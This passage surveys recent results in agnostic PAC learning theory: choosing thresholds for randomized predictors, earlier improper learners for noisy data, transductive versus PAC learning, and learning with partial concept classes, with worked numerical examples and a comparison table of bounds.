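The averaged score gives a randomized predictor. Taking a majority vote would make it deterministic, but could double its risk. Suppose the true label is +1 on a tenth of the inputs and −1 elsewhere. If 51% of the predictors are wrong on that tenth and all are right elsewhere, their average risk is 0.051 and the vote's risk is 0.10. Predicting +1 wherever at least 40% of the predictors do would make no mistakes.

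Mathiasen and colleagues choose such a threshold from the data. A classifier with threshold u predicts +1 wherever the score is at least u. If u is uniform between −1 and 1, this classifier predicts +1 at an input of score s with probability (1+s)/2, just as the randomized predictor does. The average risk over all thresholds therefore equals the randomized predictor's risk, so at least one threshold has a risk no higher than that.

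The learner picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes on the last third of the sample, which it has not used for training. Raising the threshold can only shrink the region labeled +1, so the regions for different thresholds are nested. Because of this nesting, choosing the threshold adds an error of order √(L*·log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/n, with no factor of log n.

With probability at least 1−δ, the final classifier has risk at most

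L* + 2·10⁸ · ( √(L*(d + log(48/δ))/n) + (d + log(48/δ))/n ).

The learner is improper and doesn't need to know L* or δ. A lower bound that goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi in the 1990s has the same form, with log(1/δ) and a small universal constant. For every learner, some class of VC dimension d and some distribution with best risk L* make the excess risk reach this order with probability at least δ. The rate is therefore optimal at every noise level.

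If L* = 0.05, d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, and we ignore constants, the rate with log(1/δ) has a square-root term of 0.0092 and a second term of 0.0017, for a total excess of about 0.011. The two terms are equal when L* is 0.0017, and below that level the problem is essentially as easy as the realizable one.

With its published constant, the bound at this noise level is below 1 only with more than about 5 × 10¹⁶ examples. Much of the constant comes from the threshold step, since the bound for the randomized predictor has a factor of 17,000. The learner is also impractical as described, because a cube on 10,000 points has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ corners.

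### Earlier learners for noisy data

If L* may take any value, empirical risk minimization is optimal in the worst case, with excess risk of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that it is not optimal when the bound must improve as L* falls. Over a wide range of L*, every learner that must output a classifier from the class has an excess risk of at least order √(L*·d·log(1/L*)/n) with constant probability, for some class and distribution.

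In their construction, no rule in the class labels every point correctly. For example, suppose there are 200 points whose true labels are all 1, and each rule predicts 0 on exactly ten of them. If one rule's ten points have probability 0.0038 each and the other 190 points have about 0.0051 each, that rule is the best, with risk 0.038. A learner restricted to the class must choose ten points to get wrong, and the natural choice is the ten it has seen least often.

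In 10,000 examples, the rarer points appear about 38 times each and the 190 common points about 51 times each. By chance, however, several common points will appear fewer than 38 times. As a result, about half of the learner's ten choices are common points, which adds about 0.007 to its risk. An improper learner could predict 1 everywhere.

Hanneke and colleagues also constructed an improper learner that avoids the extra logarithm. It searches for two good rules that disagree noticeably. Suppose each has risk 0.05 and they disagree on 2% of inputs. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so both are wrong on 4% of inputs. Where they agree, their error rate is 0.04/0.98, or about 0.041, so this part of the problem is easier than the whole, where each rule's error rate is 0.05.

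The learner repeats this search on the inputs where all pairs so far agree, and trains a separate rule for the other inputs. If it finds no such pair, all the good rules are similar, and an empirical risk minimizer is accurate enough. The resulting bound has the optimal square-root term, but its other term has an extra factor of log⁵(n/d), which is about 16,000 for d = 10 and n = 10,000.

Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, removed those logarithms by combining empirical risk minimizers. Their learner is computationally efficient, but its bound multiplies L* by up to 2.1. This is harmless when L* is about d/n. They asked whether their approach could lower the factor to 1, which would settle the complexity of agnostic learning. Mathiasen and colleagues settled that complexity with a different method.

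The table compares the excess risk bounds for L* = 0.05, d = 10 and δ = 0.001, with other constants set to 1.

| Learner | Factor on L* | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimizer | 1 | 0.021 | 0.0015 |
| Disagreeing pairs, 2024 | 1 | above 1 | above 1 |
| Combined empirical risk minimizers, 2025 | 2.1 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Oriented cube with a threshold, 2026 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.0009 |

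A hundred times as much data barely improves the third bound, because 0.055 of it comes from the factor on L*, which more data doesn't reduce. In the 2024 learner's bound, the term with the fifth power of the logarithm dominates until n reaches about 4 × 10¹⁸. In practice the learner can't do much worse than empirical risk minimization, because it also trains an empirical risk minimizer and keeps whichever does better on held-out data.

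### Are the two kinds of learning equivalent?

Researchers also study leave-one-out prediction for its own sake, in what they call the *transductive* model. An adversary chooses a list of labeled points, the label of one random point is hidden, and the learner predicts it from the other labeled points. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* notes that Vapnik's original idea of transduction was broader than this single-prediction version. Dughmi and colleagues asked whether learning in this model takes essentially as many examples as PAC learning, which requires a high-probability bound for random data.

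In the realizable setting, the best transductive and PAC error rates match up to constant factors and lower-order terms. Combining predictors trained on prefixes of the sample turns a good transductive learner into a good PAC learner. Conversely, a learner with expected risk ε on every realizable distribution can be trained on n draws with replacement from a list of n points. Each point is missing from the draws with probability about 0.37, so the error rate on missing points is at most about ε/0.37, which bounds the leave-one-out error by about 2.7ε.

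The second argument fails when labels are noisy, because the learner may copy the labels of the points it has drawn. It then has lower error than the best rule on those points, which can offset a large excess error on the missing ones. One could draw only εn points, so that nearly every point is missing, but the list must then be 1/ε times as long, which means a hundred times as many examples at ε = 0.01.

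For binary classification, Dughmi and colleagues avoided this loss by calculating the best transductive error directly from the Rademacher width. It is of order √(d/n), which matches PAC learning. They also proved that, for any loss between 0 and 1, a transductive learner can be converted into a PAC learner with excess risk ε by adding at most

(8/ε²)·log(2/(εδ))

examples to the number that the transductive learner needs for error ε/4. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 980,000 extra examples. The logarithm of 1/ε arises because they select the best prefix predictor on held-out data. They conjectured that the equivalence also holds for noisy problems with many labels and for most natural losses, but proved it only for two labels.

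### Rules that are undefined at some points

Partial rules add another difficulty because, with noisy data, they count as wrong wherever they are undefined. Training error can then be a poor estimate of risk, even in a very simple class of rules.

Suppose that for every set A of points, the class has a rule that predicts 0 on A and is undefined elsewhere. No point can receive both labels, so the VC dimension is 0. If every true label is 0, the rule defined only on the training points makes no training errors. An empirical risk minimizer may choose that rule and predict 1 everywhere else, which is wrong on every unseen point, even though a learner that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes.

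Zou proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) that partial classes need no more examples than ordinary ones, up to a constant factor. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for excess risk ε. The best earlier bound multiplied d by log²(d/ε), which is about 48 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01.

Zou's leave-one-out learner, which uses no graph, draws a number β uniformly between 0 and 1/2 and flips each visible label with probability β. It then finds the fewest mistakes that any rule makes on the altered list if the hidden label is −1, subtracts the fewest if the hidden label is +1, and averages this difference over all the random choices. The result is a score between −1 and 1, which is higher when +1 fits the altered data better.

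The proof tracks how many mistakes the best rule makes as noise increases. Let Φ(β) be the best rule's expected number of mistakes after each label in the list, including the hidden one, is flipped with probability β.

1. With no flips, Φ(0) = k. At β = 1/2 the labels are pure noise, so Φ(1/2) = n/2 − W/2.
2. The rate at which Φ grows with β is the sum, over all points, of the expected increase in the best rule's mistakes when that point has the wrong label instead of the right one.
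3. Up to sign, this increase is the difference that the learner uses for its score. A large increase means that the score favors the right label, and the learner's expected loss at the point is 1/2 minus half the average increase.
4. Adding up the losses over the list gives n/2 − (Φ(1/2) − Φ(0)) = k + W/2.

The expected number of leave-one-out mistakes is exactly k + W/2 on every list. For 100 seeds at one temperature, W/2 is about 4, so the learner makes about 54 mistakes on average if half of the seeds germinate and about 4 if all of them do. The drawback is that the learner makes just as many extra mistakes on average when the labels are clean, as they are when every seed germinates.

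For partial rules, the definition of the width W subtracts 1 at each undefined point, whatever the random sign. Zou's main technical step is to show that W is still at most of order √(dn). The usual proof approximates each rule by a sequence of increasingly accurate ones, but different ways of filling in undefined points can put successive approximations far apart. Zou instead allows approximations with values between −1 and 1, which keeps successive ones close together. Zou then gets the high-probability bound by averaging over prefixes and choosing a threshold, as Mathiasen and colleagues do.

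Partial classes also help determine how fast the excess risk falls when the distribution stays fixed as n grows. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) uses them to show that every class of finite VC dimension has a learner whose expected excess risk eventually falls faster than 1/√n on each distribution. The worst-case rate stays at 1/√n because the hardest distribution changes with the sample size.
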